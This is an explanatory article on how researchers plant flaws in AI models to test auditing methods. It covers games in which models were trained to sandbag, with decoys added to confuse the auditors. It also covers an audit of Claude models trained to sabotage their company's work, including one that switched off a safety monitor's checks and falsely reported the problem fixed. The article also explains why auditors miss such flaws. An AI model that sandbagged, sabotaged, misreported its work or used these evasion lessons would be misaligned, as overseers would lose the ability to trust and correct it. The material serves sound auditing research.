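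Tarun was trained on examples from a model instructed to do badly, and some of its errors looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task required two. Its abilities were also uneven, as it beat the small comparison model by about 30 points on hacking puzzles but was no better at coding. Beren was trained on weaker models' real mistakes, which looked more natural.

For the final game, the red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, added decoys, and changed some of the evaluations. Because it made these changes at the same time, comparing the two games can't show how much each change mattered.

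### The blue team's defeat

The table gives the blue team's probability that each model in the final game was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many evaluations | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only, with decoys | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with decoys | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with decoys | 91% | 49% |
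| Yew | Benign, a small model that looked larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two of the five in phase two. Calling every model benign would have been correct for three of them. After phase one, the blue team reported that Cedar, a sandbagger, was "the only model that should be deployed".

The percentages probably don't reflect the blue team's real confidence. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated them to meet the referee's thresholds, which would explain why two of the phase-two figures are exactly 49%.

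The blue team also estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging on each evaluation. In four cases, a model was hiding at least 10 points of ability, three involving Cedar and one involving Oak. In phase one, the team gave a probability of 75% or more in seven cases, and only one was correct. Even its correct verdict on Oak rested partly on the wrong evaluation. It gave 92% to a reasoning test on which Oak wasn't sandbagging, and 75% to the hacking puzzles. In phase two, it gave 75% or more in eight cases, including three of the four real ones, so it improved much more at locating sandbagging than at classifying models.

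The improvement came from training a model on a single correct answer from an evaluation and checking how much its score rose. This exposed Cedar, but the blue team ran out of time before trying it on the hacking puzzles, the only place where Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. Training on one task often restored Cedar's ability on others, but did almost nothing for Oak. A method that works well on a widespread flaw can therefore miss one confined to a single task if the auditor doesn't test that task.

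The same method also raised false alarms. Baobab, a benign model, improved by 10 points on a set of science questions after training, so the blue team kept accusing it.

### Decoys and innocent oddities

Odd behaviour is evidence of a flaw only if flawed models behave oddly more often than benign ones. The red team removed most of that difference by planting odd habits as decoys, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of reasoning. One of the three models with planted habits was a sandbagger, as was one of the two without, so the blue team could infer almost nothing about sandbagging from a strange habit.

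The decoys also undermined one of the blue team's better tools, deception probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's activations. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many evaluations, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. The blue team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. This was one of several reasons it didn't trust the probes, so Baobab's decoy may have helped protect Cedar.

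In the trial game, the benign models were unmodified, so an auditor could have identified both sandbaggers just by detecting that they had been fine-tuned. The final game was fairer in this respect because two of the benign models were decoys that had also been fine-tuned.

Some of the innocent oddities that drew suspicion had not been planted. Yew, a copy of the small comparison model altered to look larger, performed about as well as the original. The blue team mistook its ordinary weakness for sandbagging because they expected the models in the game to be more capable than the comparison model. An AI agent that read the transcripts suspected Baobab because its score of 49.9% on the science questions was so close to half that the model might have chosen it to look unremarkable. Baobab was in fact doing better on those questions than the model it came from.

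Unmodified models can also look guilty. In the trial game, an automated search for deliberate errors returned 73 hits for one of the benign models, by far the most of any model. Decoys can therefore introduce placement bias too. If designers plant more decoys than auditors would meet in practice, or more confusing ones, the test will overstate how often auditors accuse innocent models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a rule requiring more obviously harmless decoys might have reduced the false alarms.

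### Ten models and one blue team

The two games used ten models and one blue team, whose members changed somewhat. In a commentary on the results, Taylor and Bloom say this is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase of the final game, though not the same one. One success in two is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 99%. The team also couldn't play again with the same models once it knew the answers, whereas AuditBench could run its AI investigator on each model as often as needed.

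With so few models, accidental patterns in the red team's choices can matter a great deal. All four sandbaggers in the two games came from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and none of the benign models in the final game did. An auditor who had noticed this after the trial game, and could recognise that model, might have classified all five models in the final game correctly. The only safeguard was the rule against identifying the original models. Taylor and Bloom say better communication between the two halves of the red team could have prevented the overlap.

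A missing evaluation could also hint that a model was benign. The red team left out the hacking puzzles for Baobab and Maple because fine-tuning had lowered each model's score on them by about 10 points. That was more than the rules allowed for a benign model, a limit that didn't apply to sandbaggers. The blue team evidently didn't use this clue, since it rated both models over 90% likely to be sandbagging in phase one. The clue resembles the leak in the backdoored programs, where the designers' rule for keeping examples made some labels easier to predict.

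### Sabotage in a company's real work

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write code and do research for later models, so a malicious model would have many opportunities to harm the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch such a model. The test used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal systems, of which three were saboteurs and two were benign.

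To decide where the sabotage would go, the researchers started with real requests from inside the company, including coding sessions. They then had a model produce training examples in three steps:

1. It rated each request from 1 to 10 for how likely it was to be part of Anthropic's work.
2. If the rating was 5 or higher, it considered at least three ways to do damage and wrote a sabotaged reply.
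3. If the rating was lower, it tried to give the best reply it could.

The situations and their frequency came from real work, while an AI model chose the flaw in each one. Two of the saboteurs were trained on subtle sabotage, and one of these was also trained on invented documents describing its behaviour. The third was trained on sabotage meant to do as much damage as possible.

Treutlein and colleagues call all three "overt" because they didn't train the models to evade an audit and because each sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, for example, one model switched off the monitor's checks for misbehaviour and reported that the problem was fixed.

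The audit began with Petri, the automated tool also used in AuditBench. Run with the same settings as a real audit, it produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, a study author who also reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review these. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models.

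Luck is unlikely to explain getting all five right. Someone guessing by coin toss would do so one time in 32, and someone who knew that exactly three models were saboteurs would do so one time in ten.

### How averages hid the sabotage

Without Bowman, the automated auditor exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always mentioned sabotage by the other two, but its overall reports omitted it. Their average scores were also no higher than the benign models' scores.

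An average score can hide strong evidence. Suppose an audit produces 2,000 transcripts with an average suspicion score of 3 out of 10. If 20 of them contain obvious sabotage and score 10 instead of 3, the average rises only to 3.07. But an auditor who reads the 20 highest-scoring transcripts will find sabotage in almost all of them, as long as few innocent ones score as high. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading high-scoring transcripts, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

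The average scores were less useful for finding the saboteurs because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. One wrote a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. This unplanned misbehaviour had the same effect as a planted decoy. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

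For sandbagging, averages may be better evidence than single answers. One wrong answer can look like an honest mistake, and only a pattern over many tasks reveals that a model is holding back. Treutlein and colleagues say that their automated auditors haven't yet investigated such patterns effectively. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a similar problem in an earlier exercise, where the automated audit found 7 of 10 planted quirks. One of the three it missed was a kind of research sandbagging that could be mistaken for ordinary weakness.

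### Sabotage outside its intended place

The saboteurs were supposed to work normally for anyone other than Anthropic, but some of their sabotage spread to other coding work, especially in sessions formatted like their training data. The two subtler saboteurs did something blatant in less than 1% of their replies to customers' coding requests.

A large search can still find behaviour this rare. If 0.5% of replies contain obvious sabotage, the chance of at least one in 500 replies is about 92%. Bowman found examples in both Anthropic's work and unrelated work, and Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the spread to unrelated work made his task easier. If the sabotage had been confined to Anthropic's work, as the designers intended, the automated auditor would have had to invent convincing examples of that internal work to see any of it.

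The designers' plan therefore doesn't fully describe where the flaws were. To know how far a planted behaviour has spread, researchers have to test the finished models on other kinds of work, as Treutlein and colleagues did.

### What the auditors knew beforehand

Both sets of auditors knew what kind of flaw to look for. The blue team looked for sandbagging on a short list of evaluations, and Bowman had to sort models into saboteurs and benign ones. Taylor and Bloom describe the sandbagging game as weighing evidence about a hypothesis set in advance. Someone auditing a new model first has to think of the right hypothesis, which the AuditBench investigator often failed to do.

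This knowledge can raise a detection rate. Anthropic's audit already scored transcripts for "Unprompted Sabotage of Anthropic", which covered the planted flaw. Petri's default scenarios, which had misled the AuditBench investigator, matched the saboteurs' flaw much better. Anthropic's audit used far more seed instructions, but its designers and the people who trained the saboteurs worked at the same company and had the same danger in mind.

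Expecting to find flawed models can also lead to false accusations. In these audits, 40 or 60% of the models were flawed, and the share among models awaiting release is probably much lower. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly accuses 10% of benign ones. If 40% of the models are flawed, 86% of those accused will be flawed, but if only 1% are flawed, that figure falls to 8%. A standard of evidence that works well in an auditing game could therefore produce mostly false accusations when auditing models before release.

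Neither study varied what its auditors knew, so the size of these effects is unknown. They could be large, since Slater and colleagues found that a short description of a behaviour could greatly change how much of it an auditor elicited.

### Difficult places and likely places

The red team chose difficult evaluations and tasks with many steps because it expected sandbagging to be harder to spot there. It had also seen which methods worked in the trial game. Its results are therefore better evidence of auditors' weak points than of how often auditors would catch sandbagging that arose naturally. The exercise was closer to a worst-case test, though the red team had limited time and had to follow rules that a real opponent could ignore.

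The planted models may also be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, Taylor and colleagues point out that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to sandbag, which could give it away, but that it might also actively resist attempts to bring out its abilities.

Anthropic's design tests whether an audit covers the situations in which a saboteur would usually work. Using real requests makes those situations realistic, but the saboteur was following instructions. The rule of sabotaging every request rated 5 or higher also spread the sabotage widely across ordinary work. A careful saboteur might wait for a few important tasks, which would be rare in a typical sample of requests.

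Neither audit measured how well someone could guess where the defects were planted without examining the models. In hindsight, guessing "hacking puzzles" would have been right for three of the four sandbaggers in the two games. Nobody made that guess in advance, so it isn't a prior-only baseline. Two of the three also sandbagged on several other evaluations, so many other guesses would have been right about them too.

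In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cites the saboteur audit as part of its evidence that its methods would catch a dangerous model. It cautions that such exercises used weaker models and that it hasn't fully repeated them with its newest tools or most capable models.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed that report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. It warned that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. These natural defects led METR to suspect that others remained undetected. Because the total number of natural defects is unknown, the misses don't give a detection rate to compare with Bowman's three out of three.

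## Choosing, disguising and checking where defects are planted

Designers can remove much of the placement bias from a test by choosing where a defect goes separately from writing it. If they draw the location at random, the writer's habits affect only how the defect is written. Before drawing locations, they have to decide whether they want to measure a natural rate or a worst case, because the two need different placements.

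### Listing the places and drawing from them

The designers start by listing every place where a defect could sit, before anyone has a particular defect in mind. Someone who starts from an idea for a defect considers only the places that the idea suggests. The list might contain every function in a program, or every combination of behaviour type and trigger type for a model.

They then sort the places into strata, groups whose members should be about equally hard to inspect. They fix the number of defects for each stratum and use a random-number generator to pick places within it, a method called stratified random placement. Without strata, a small group can end up with no defects. If 5% of the places are configuration files, 30 places drawn at random from the whole list will include no configuration files about 21% of the time.

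*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test tools for examining models. Each of its 720 small models makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model's hidden rule uses one to four of those facts, and the researchers chose the rule and the facts it uses at random. They trained 20 models for each combination of four rule sizes, three kinds of decision and three ways of explaining a decision (truthfully, falsely or not at all).

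An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some runs it also received relevance scores, which estimate from the model's internals how much each fact contributed to a decision. The table shows the agent's accuracy on the models that were not trained to explain themselves.

| Facts in the hidden rule | Decisions only | With relevance scores | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
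| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 3.6 |

If the researchers had planted only one-fact rules, the scores would have looked almost useless. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, though, that by using random rules they gave up some realism for control.

A random draw can also produce a defect that doesn't belong in its stratum. Suppose a rule uses two yes-or-no facts and gives "yes" for two of the four possible combinations. In four of the six such rules, the answer depends on only one of the facts. Designers should therefore measure each rule after drawing it. Wang and colleagues had to remove rule simplicity as a confounder when they re-examined these models.

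Writing a working defect is harder in a place somebody else chose than in an easy place the writer picked, so some attempts will fail. The designers shouldn't move a failed defect somewhere easier, since that brings the bias back. They can instead set a fixed number of attempts for each place and publish how often they failed there.

Researchers also have to confirm that the planted defects work. Six of 13 AuditBench models failed the preregistered check in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. A defect can also work but be somewhere other than its recorded location. Wang and colleagues test for this with pairs of medical questions that differ only in whether they contain the trigger, such as a patient of a particular sex. If the model gives the biased answer to both questions, the bias doesn't depend on the trigger, and an auditor can find it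 without using the trigger.

### Matching natural frequencies

Planting the same number of defects in every place and averaging the results is the wrong way to estimate a natural rate, because natural defects are more common in some places than others. In the three-place example from the first section, this method gave 53% when the true rate was 43%. Designers who know what share of natural defects occurs in each place can plant defects in the same proportions instead.

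Language models can only partly copy the mistakes people make. *Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues, 2024) compared bugs that GPT-4 put into programs with the mistakes of computing students. One prompt gave no guidance, another listed the students' types of mistake, and a third also gave the frequency of each type. In a study of Java programs, 68.8% of the bugs written without guidance were of types not on the list. This fell to 6.4% with the list and 9.6% with the list and frequencies.

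Given the frequencies, GPT-4 produced bugs that no longer differed significantly from the students' mistakes. But the published statistics appear to come from comparing three broad groups of error, not all 18 types, and the shares of individual types still differed widely. Mismatched parentheses made up 33.1% of the students' mistakes and 17.6% of GPT-4's bugs.

A second study covered only off-by-one errors, in which a program stepping through a list starts or stops one position too early or too late. In this study, all three sets of bugs differed significantly from the students' mistakes.

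| Type of error | Students | No guidance | List of types | List and frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end | 64.6% | 20% | 21% | 30% |
| Skips the first item | 20.9% | 13% | 21% | 21% |
| Skips the last item | 7.5% | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| Reads before the start | 6.9% | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Other, combined or no bug | 0% | 48% | 17% | 9% |

Given only the list, GPT-4 divided its bugs almost equally among the four types. When the prompt also included the frequencies, the split shifted slightly toward the students' pattern. One likely reason the shift was small is that each request asked for five bugs. If a set of five includes every type, even the rarest makes up at least 20% of it.

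MacNeil and colleagues suggest a better method, in which a program picks the type of bug at random with the right probabilities and the model only writes the bug. The same method works for choosing where to plant bugs. The bugs still aren't natural, since GPT-4 often added a comment identifying the bug and occasionally made mistakes that a student is unlikely to make, such as an "if" with no condition.

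Natural shares are also hard to obtain. The frequencies of students' mistakes vary between courses and tasks, and records contain only the defects that somebody noticed. Suppose the records come from an auditor with the detection rates in the three-place example (0.9, 0.5 and 0.2). If the true shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, the recorded shares would be 42%, 35% and 23%. A test that planted defects in the recorded shares would give an overall detection rate of 60% instead of 43%. Dividing each recorded count by the detection rate for its place corrects this, but only if the auditor finds natural defects in that place as often as planted ones.

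### Reweighting the results

Designers can also plant defects in any proportions they choose and correct the result afterwards. They weight each defect found by pᵢ/qᵢ, the share of natural defects that occur in that place divided by the share of planted defects put there. The table applies this correction to 100 planted defects in the three-place example.

| Place | Planted | Found | Weight (pᵢ/qᵢ) | Weighted finds |
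|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 63 | 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.286 | 18 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | | 43 |

The corrected rate is 43%, equal to the natural rate. But each find in place C counts five times, so one lucky find there raises the result by five points. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 7.2 points for the corrected rate and 3.6 points for the raw rate of 75%.

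A better allocation makes the correction more precise. Planting 100 defects in the natural shares would give a standard error of 4.2 points, only slightly lower than the 4.5 points from planting a third of them in each place. An equal split is therefore a sensible way to collect data when nobody knows the natural shares, as long as the designers don't report the plain average.

If the natural shares are uncertain, readers can calculate the corrected rate for a range of shares. For example, if place C holds between 40 and 60% of natural defects and the rest are split between A and B in a 2-to-3 ratio, the corrected rate is between 38 and 48%.

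Reweighting fails for places where no defects were planted, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose the designers had planted nothing in place C, which holds 50 of every 100 natural defects. They would know only that, of every 100 natural defects, the auditor finds 33 in A and B. The overall detection rate could be anything from 33%, if the auditor finds none of the defects in C, to 83%, if it finds them all. Reweighting also can't correct for signs that a defect was planted.

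### Planting for the worst case

An opponent chooses places to avoid detection. As the section on hiding places explained, if the auditor has time to inspect only one place, the opponent does best by making every place equally worth inspecting. Suppose the auditor finds a defect in place i with chance aᵢ if it looks there and one is there. This differs from dᵢ in the first section, which also depends on how often the auditor looks there. If the designer uses place i with probability hᵢ, a general rule follows in three steps:

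1. At the best placement, hᵢ × aᵢ equals the same number v for every place.
2. It follows that hᵢ = v ÷ aᵢ, so the designer plants in proportion to 1/aᵢ.
3. The probabilities add up to 1, so v = 1 ÷ Σ (1/aᵢ).

For detection chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, this gives the same probabilities as before (0.137, 0.247 and 0.616), and the auditor finds the defect 12.3% of the time. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) gives this solution and shows that the auditor's best reply is to inspect the places with the same probabilities. As with random exam keys, designers can publish the rule because knowing it doesn't help the auditor.

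The solution changes if the auditor can inspect more places. Gal, Alpern and Casas (2015), in *Prey Should Hide More Randomly When Predator Attacks More Persistently*, review a result from an earlier paper, *Succession of hide–seek and pursuit–evasion at heterogeneous locations*. For an auditor who inspects k different places, the detection rate under the best play on both sides is:

detection rate = the smaller of k × v and the lowest aᵢ

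With two inspections, the auditor would find 24.7% of defects if the designer planted them in proportion to 1/aᵢ. The designer can do better by putting every defect in the third place, where the auditor finds only 20% even if it always looks there. This is the better choice once the number of inspections, k, exceeds the lowest aᵢ divided by v (1.62 in this example).

The rule also changes if each place can hold only a limited number of defects. Suppose each of the three places can hold one, the designer plants two, and the auditor inspects one place. In Bahamondes and Dahan's solution, the designer always plants one defect in the third place and puts the other in the second place 64% of the time and the first 36%. The auditor never inspects the third place because it would probably miss the single defect there. On average, it finds 16% of the defects.

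Some auditors keep looking until they find something, so the designer wants the search to take as long as possible. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) describes a reasonable rule, which is to plant defects in each place in proportion to the time an inspection takes divided by its chance of success. The rule is optimal only in special cases. If the three places took one, two and four hours to inspect, a designer following the rule would use them 4%, 16% and 80% of the time. The rule assumes that a second look has the same chance of success as the first, but an AI auditor that misses a flaw because it doesn't understand the code will probably miss it again.

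All these rules need estimates of aᵢ, which designers can get from a pilot by directing the auditor to one place at a time. Small pilots give poor estimates. If the true aᵢ for the third place were 0.4 instead of 0.2, an auditor who always looked there would find 25% of the defects, compared with 18% under the correct placement. A placement designed against one auditor also puts that auditor at a disadvantage when it is compared with others. For a fairer comparison, designers can give all auditors the same evenly spread defects and report each one's lowest detection rate.

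### Disguising the plants

Choosing good places for defects doesn't help if the auditor can recognise the edits that planted them. Designers can disguise these edits by adding sham edits, which are harmless changes made by the same process. They draw places for both from the same list, give the same writer the same instructions apart from the flaw, and apply the same formatting. An auditor who notices that a function has been changed then can't tell from that alone whether it contains a defect.

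This method includes having the same author write both classes, but that isn't enough, because Debsarkar and Nahata's word-count classifier still did better than chance when one model had written every program.

Adding sham edits roughly doubles the amount designers have to write. Some sham edits will break something by accident, so designers have to test them as carefully as the defects. Reusing failed planting attempts as sham edits would save work, but it would bring back the selection leak found in the backdoored programs.

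Decoys should also be drawn at random. Zhong and colleagues trained models to explain their decisions falsely by citing randomly drawn facts that the real rule didn't use, so they could calculate how often an agent would name those facts by chance. Agents that read the explanations named them 21.8% of the time, compared with an expected 15.2%, so the decoys did mislead them.

Using several independent designers can make a test harder to predict if their habits differ. Suppose there are ten places, and each of five designers puts 55% of the defects in a favourite place and 5% in each of the others. If the favourites are all different, the best single guess is right 15% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. If the designers share a favourite, it's right 55% of the time, however many designers there are. Five prompts to the same AI model may therefore be little better than one designer,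 because the model may favour the same place each time.

Finally, designers can keep the placements secret. The TrojAI programme tested backdoor detectors on data that the developers never saw (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). It released other datasets for research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public leaderboard.

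Keeping placements secret prevents an auditor from memorising them, but it doesn't remove any pattern they share with published placements. Outsiders also can't check a secret test. Designers can partly solve this by publishing the list of possible locations, the rule for drawing from it, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the draw. When they later release the draw, anyone can confirm that they didn't change it.

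TrojAI also found that supposedly clean models can contain "natural trojans", which are false shortcuts the models have learned, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker might exploit these like a planted backdoor. A detector that flagged such a model would be marked as raising a false alarm, even though it had found a real weakness. Designers should therefore examine the clean items that auditors flag most often before counting those flags as errors.

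### Measuring a prior-only baseline

Tests of AI models that answer questions about images provide a good example of how to measure a prior-only baseline. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how well a language model could answer the questions without the images. They divided each test into five parts and scored the model on each part after training it on the questions and answers in the other four. They compared the result with the same model's score before this training.

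| Test | Before training | After training on the other parts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two biggest gains came from tests that build their questions from templates. In VSI-Bench, for example, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". An untrained guesser would have missed such patterns. It scored about the same on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench (25.5) and MMStar (24.2), but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, training hardly helped, yet the stronger model GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, probably from general knowledge.

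A similar experiment on planted defects could use 100 machine-learning projects, each divided into the same ten labelled places, such as data loading, the training loop and evaluation. Four designers, including people and different AI models, would each choose a place for one defect in every project, and a random-number generator would provide a fifth set of choices. This would give 500 placements. Nobody would have to write the defects, because the experiment concerns only where they would be placed.

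Three guessers would then rank the ten places for each defect without seeing the project:

- an AI model with the same instructions as the auditor and no examples;
- a program that counts where the same designer planted defects in other projects and ranks the places by frequency;
- a program that does the same with the other designers' choices.

The first guesser would measure whether designers choose places that anyone would expect. The second would measure habits that an auditor could learn from a published test, and the third would measure whether different designers share those habits. The AI model should get the same information as the auditor. For example, the auditors in *Distill to Detect* had no hint of the planted preference's subject, not even a broad category such as animals or drinks, so a guesser that knew the category would set the baseline too high.

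The main score would be the share of defects that are in the guesser's first choice of place, which is 10% by chance. A second score would be the share that are in any of its top choices, counting as many choices as the auditor can inspect. With three inspections, this score is 30% by chance. If the guesser scored 50%, an auditor using expectations alone could inspect the right place 20 percentage points more often than by chance.

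The experiment needs about 86 placements for an 80% chance of detecting a first-choice score of 20% at the usual 5% significance level, so one hundred per designer is enough to detect a strong habit. Detecting a score of 15% would take about 316, so the four designers' 400 placements combined might reveal a weak habit that they share. Choices for the same project may resemble each other, which would make the effective sample somewhat smaller. The 100 random placements are a check on the experiment itself. A guesser should get about 5 to 16 of them right, and a much higher score would mean that information had leaked.

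Brown and colleagues' full procedure took only about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, and counting the places where defects are planted takes almost no computing. They point out, however, that such a score is only a lower limit, since a better guesser might find patterns that this one missed.

If the baseline is high, the designers may want to delete the most predictable defects. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. A trained model's score without images fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with images fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Similar pruning in a planted-defect test would change the shares qᵢ and could replace one placement bias with another. Designers can avoid this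 by drawing new places at random instead.

### Telling planted defects from natural ones

The guessing experiment can't detect signs that a defect was planted, because the guesser never sees the defect. Designers can check for such signs by showing a judge one planted and one natural defect and asking which was planted. A judge who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, developed a test of this kind for Petri's simulated conversations. They paired each audit transcript with transcripts of real use and asked a Claude model which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit. Across 50 audits of coding tasks, it averaged 4.6% when Petri's auditor invented everything. When the auditor could use real system prompts,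 tool definitions and codebases, the average rose to 32.8%, which means the model still chose correctly about two thirds of the time.

The judge's written reasoning helps identify the marks. It often described the invented settings as "too clean", but did so much less often with the real resources. Inconsistent tool results became slightly more common, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated setting.

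The score depends heavily on which real examples are used in the comparison. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, the judge tended to pick harmful requests as the tests, so it could spot an audit from its subject alone. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real resources. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

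They also tried showing the judge many real transcripts and one audit, but dropped this because it was expensive and the judge could identify the audit by irrelevant features such as length.

Designers can run the comparison twice, once with planted and natural defects paired by kind, size and place. In that version, a judge can succeed only by recognising marks of planting. A judge who guesses on 100 pairs will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so a small test can't rule out faint marks. Matching natural examples are scarce for model organisms, so designers can instead use the naturalness measures from the section on training traces, which compare the planted model with the original.

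In the other version, the judge sees only the two places, so the test measures placement bias itself. In the three-place example, a judge who knew both the designers' shares and the natural ones would pick the planted defect 78.5% of the time, counting ties as half right. If the designers had matched the natural shares, that figure would be 50%.

Both versions need natural defects, and the available ones are those somebody noticed. Low realism also doesn't always change a test's result. In Kissane and colleagues' main experiment, the audited model cheated about as often in the more realistic settings as in the less realistic ones.

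### Reporting results by place

A report should give the results for each place, because readers can't reweight a single total using their own figures for the share of natural defects in each place. The last column shows 95% intervals for the earlier example.

| Place | Planted | Found | Detection rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 63 | 90% | 81–95% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 50% | 30–70% |
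| C | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6–51% |

Readers can use the table to calculate the natural rate for any mix of places and to see that the worst case is based on ten defects. Very fine divisions leave too few defects in each place, so designers should choose the groups before seeing the results to avoid regrouping until the auditor looks good or bad.

### Cost, plausibility and comparability

A team that could write 100 defects for a simple test might manage only 40 under the full procedure, because it also has to list places, write sham edits and collect natural examples. For a team with a small budget, the steps that take the least work are recording the place of every defect and measuring the prior-only baseline. Both can also be done for existing tests. Sham edits matter most when auditors see clean and flawed items side by side.

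Another objection is that random placement produces implausible defects, a problem already seen in airport security. Many airports test their X-ray screeners with software that projects images of weapons onto images of real luggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 such images. The screeners judged that 24% had visible flaws of position or alignment, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, most commonly a weapon where no terrorist would hide it.

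At least one of these faults appeared in 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a bag. Among the images with a bag, Riz à Porta and colleagues found fewer faults in cluttered images and in those where other objects covered the weapon. Designers could reject the implausible images, but this would leave a harder set.

A designer who rejects an implausible defect should write another for the same place, so that the rejection doesn't change each place's share of the defects. If no plausible defect could occur there, the place has a natural share of zero and doesn't belong in a test of the natural rate. It may still belong in a worst-case test, since an opponent might choose a place because nobody expects a defect there.

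Drawing new random placements for each test also makes scores harder to compare. If two auditors each find 43% of natural defects, and each takes a test with its own 100 randomly placed defects, their scores will differ by at least ten points about one time in six. Giving both auditors the same defects removes the part of this difference that comes from which defects were drawn. For comparisons over several years, designers can keep some defects in every edition and redraw the rest. The repeated defects must stay secret, and if scores on them rise much faster than on the new ones, auditors have probably learned the answers.
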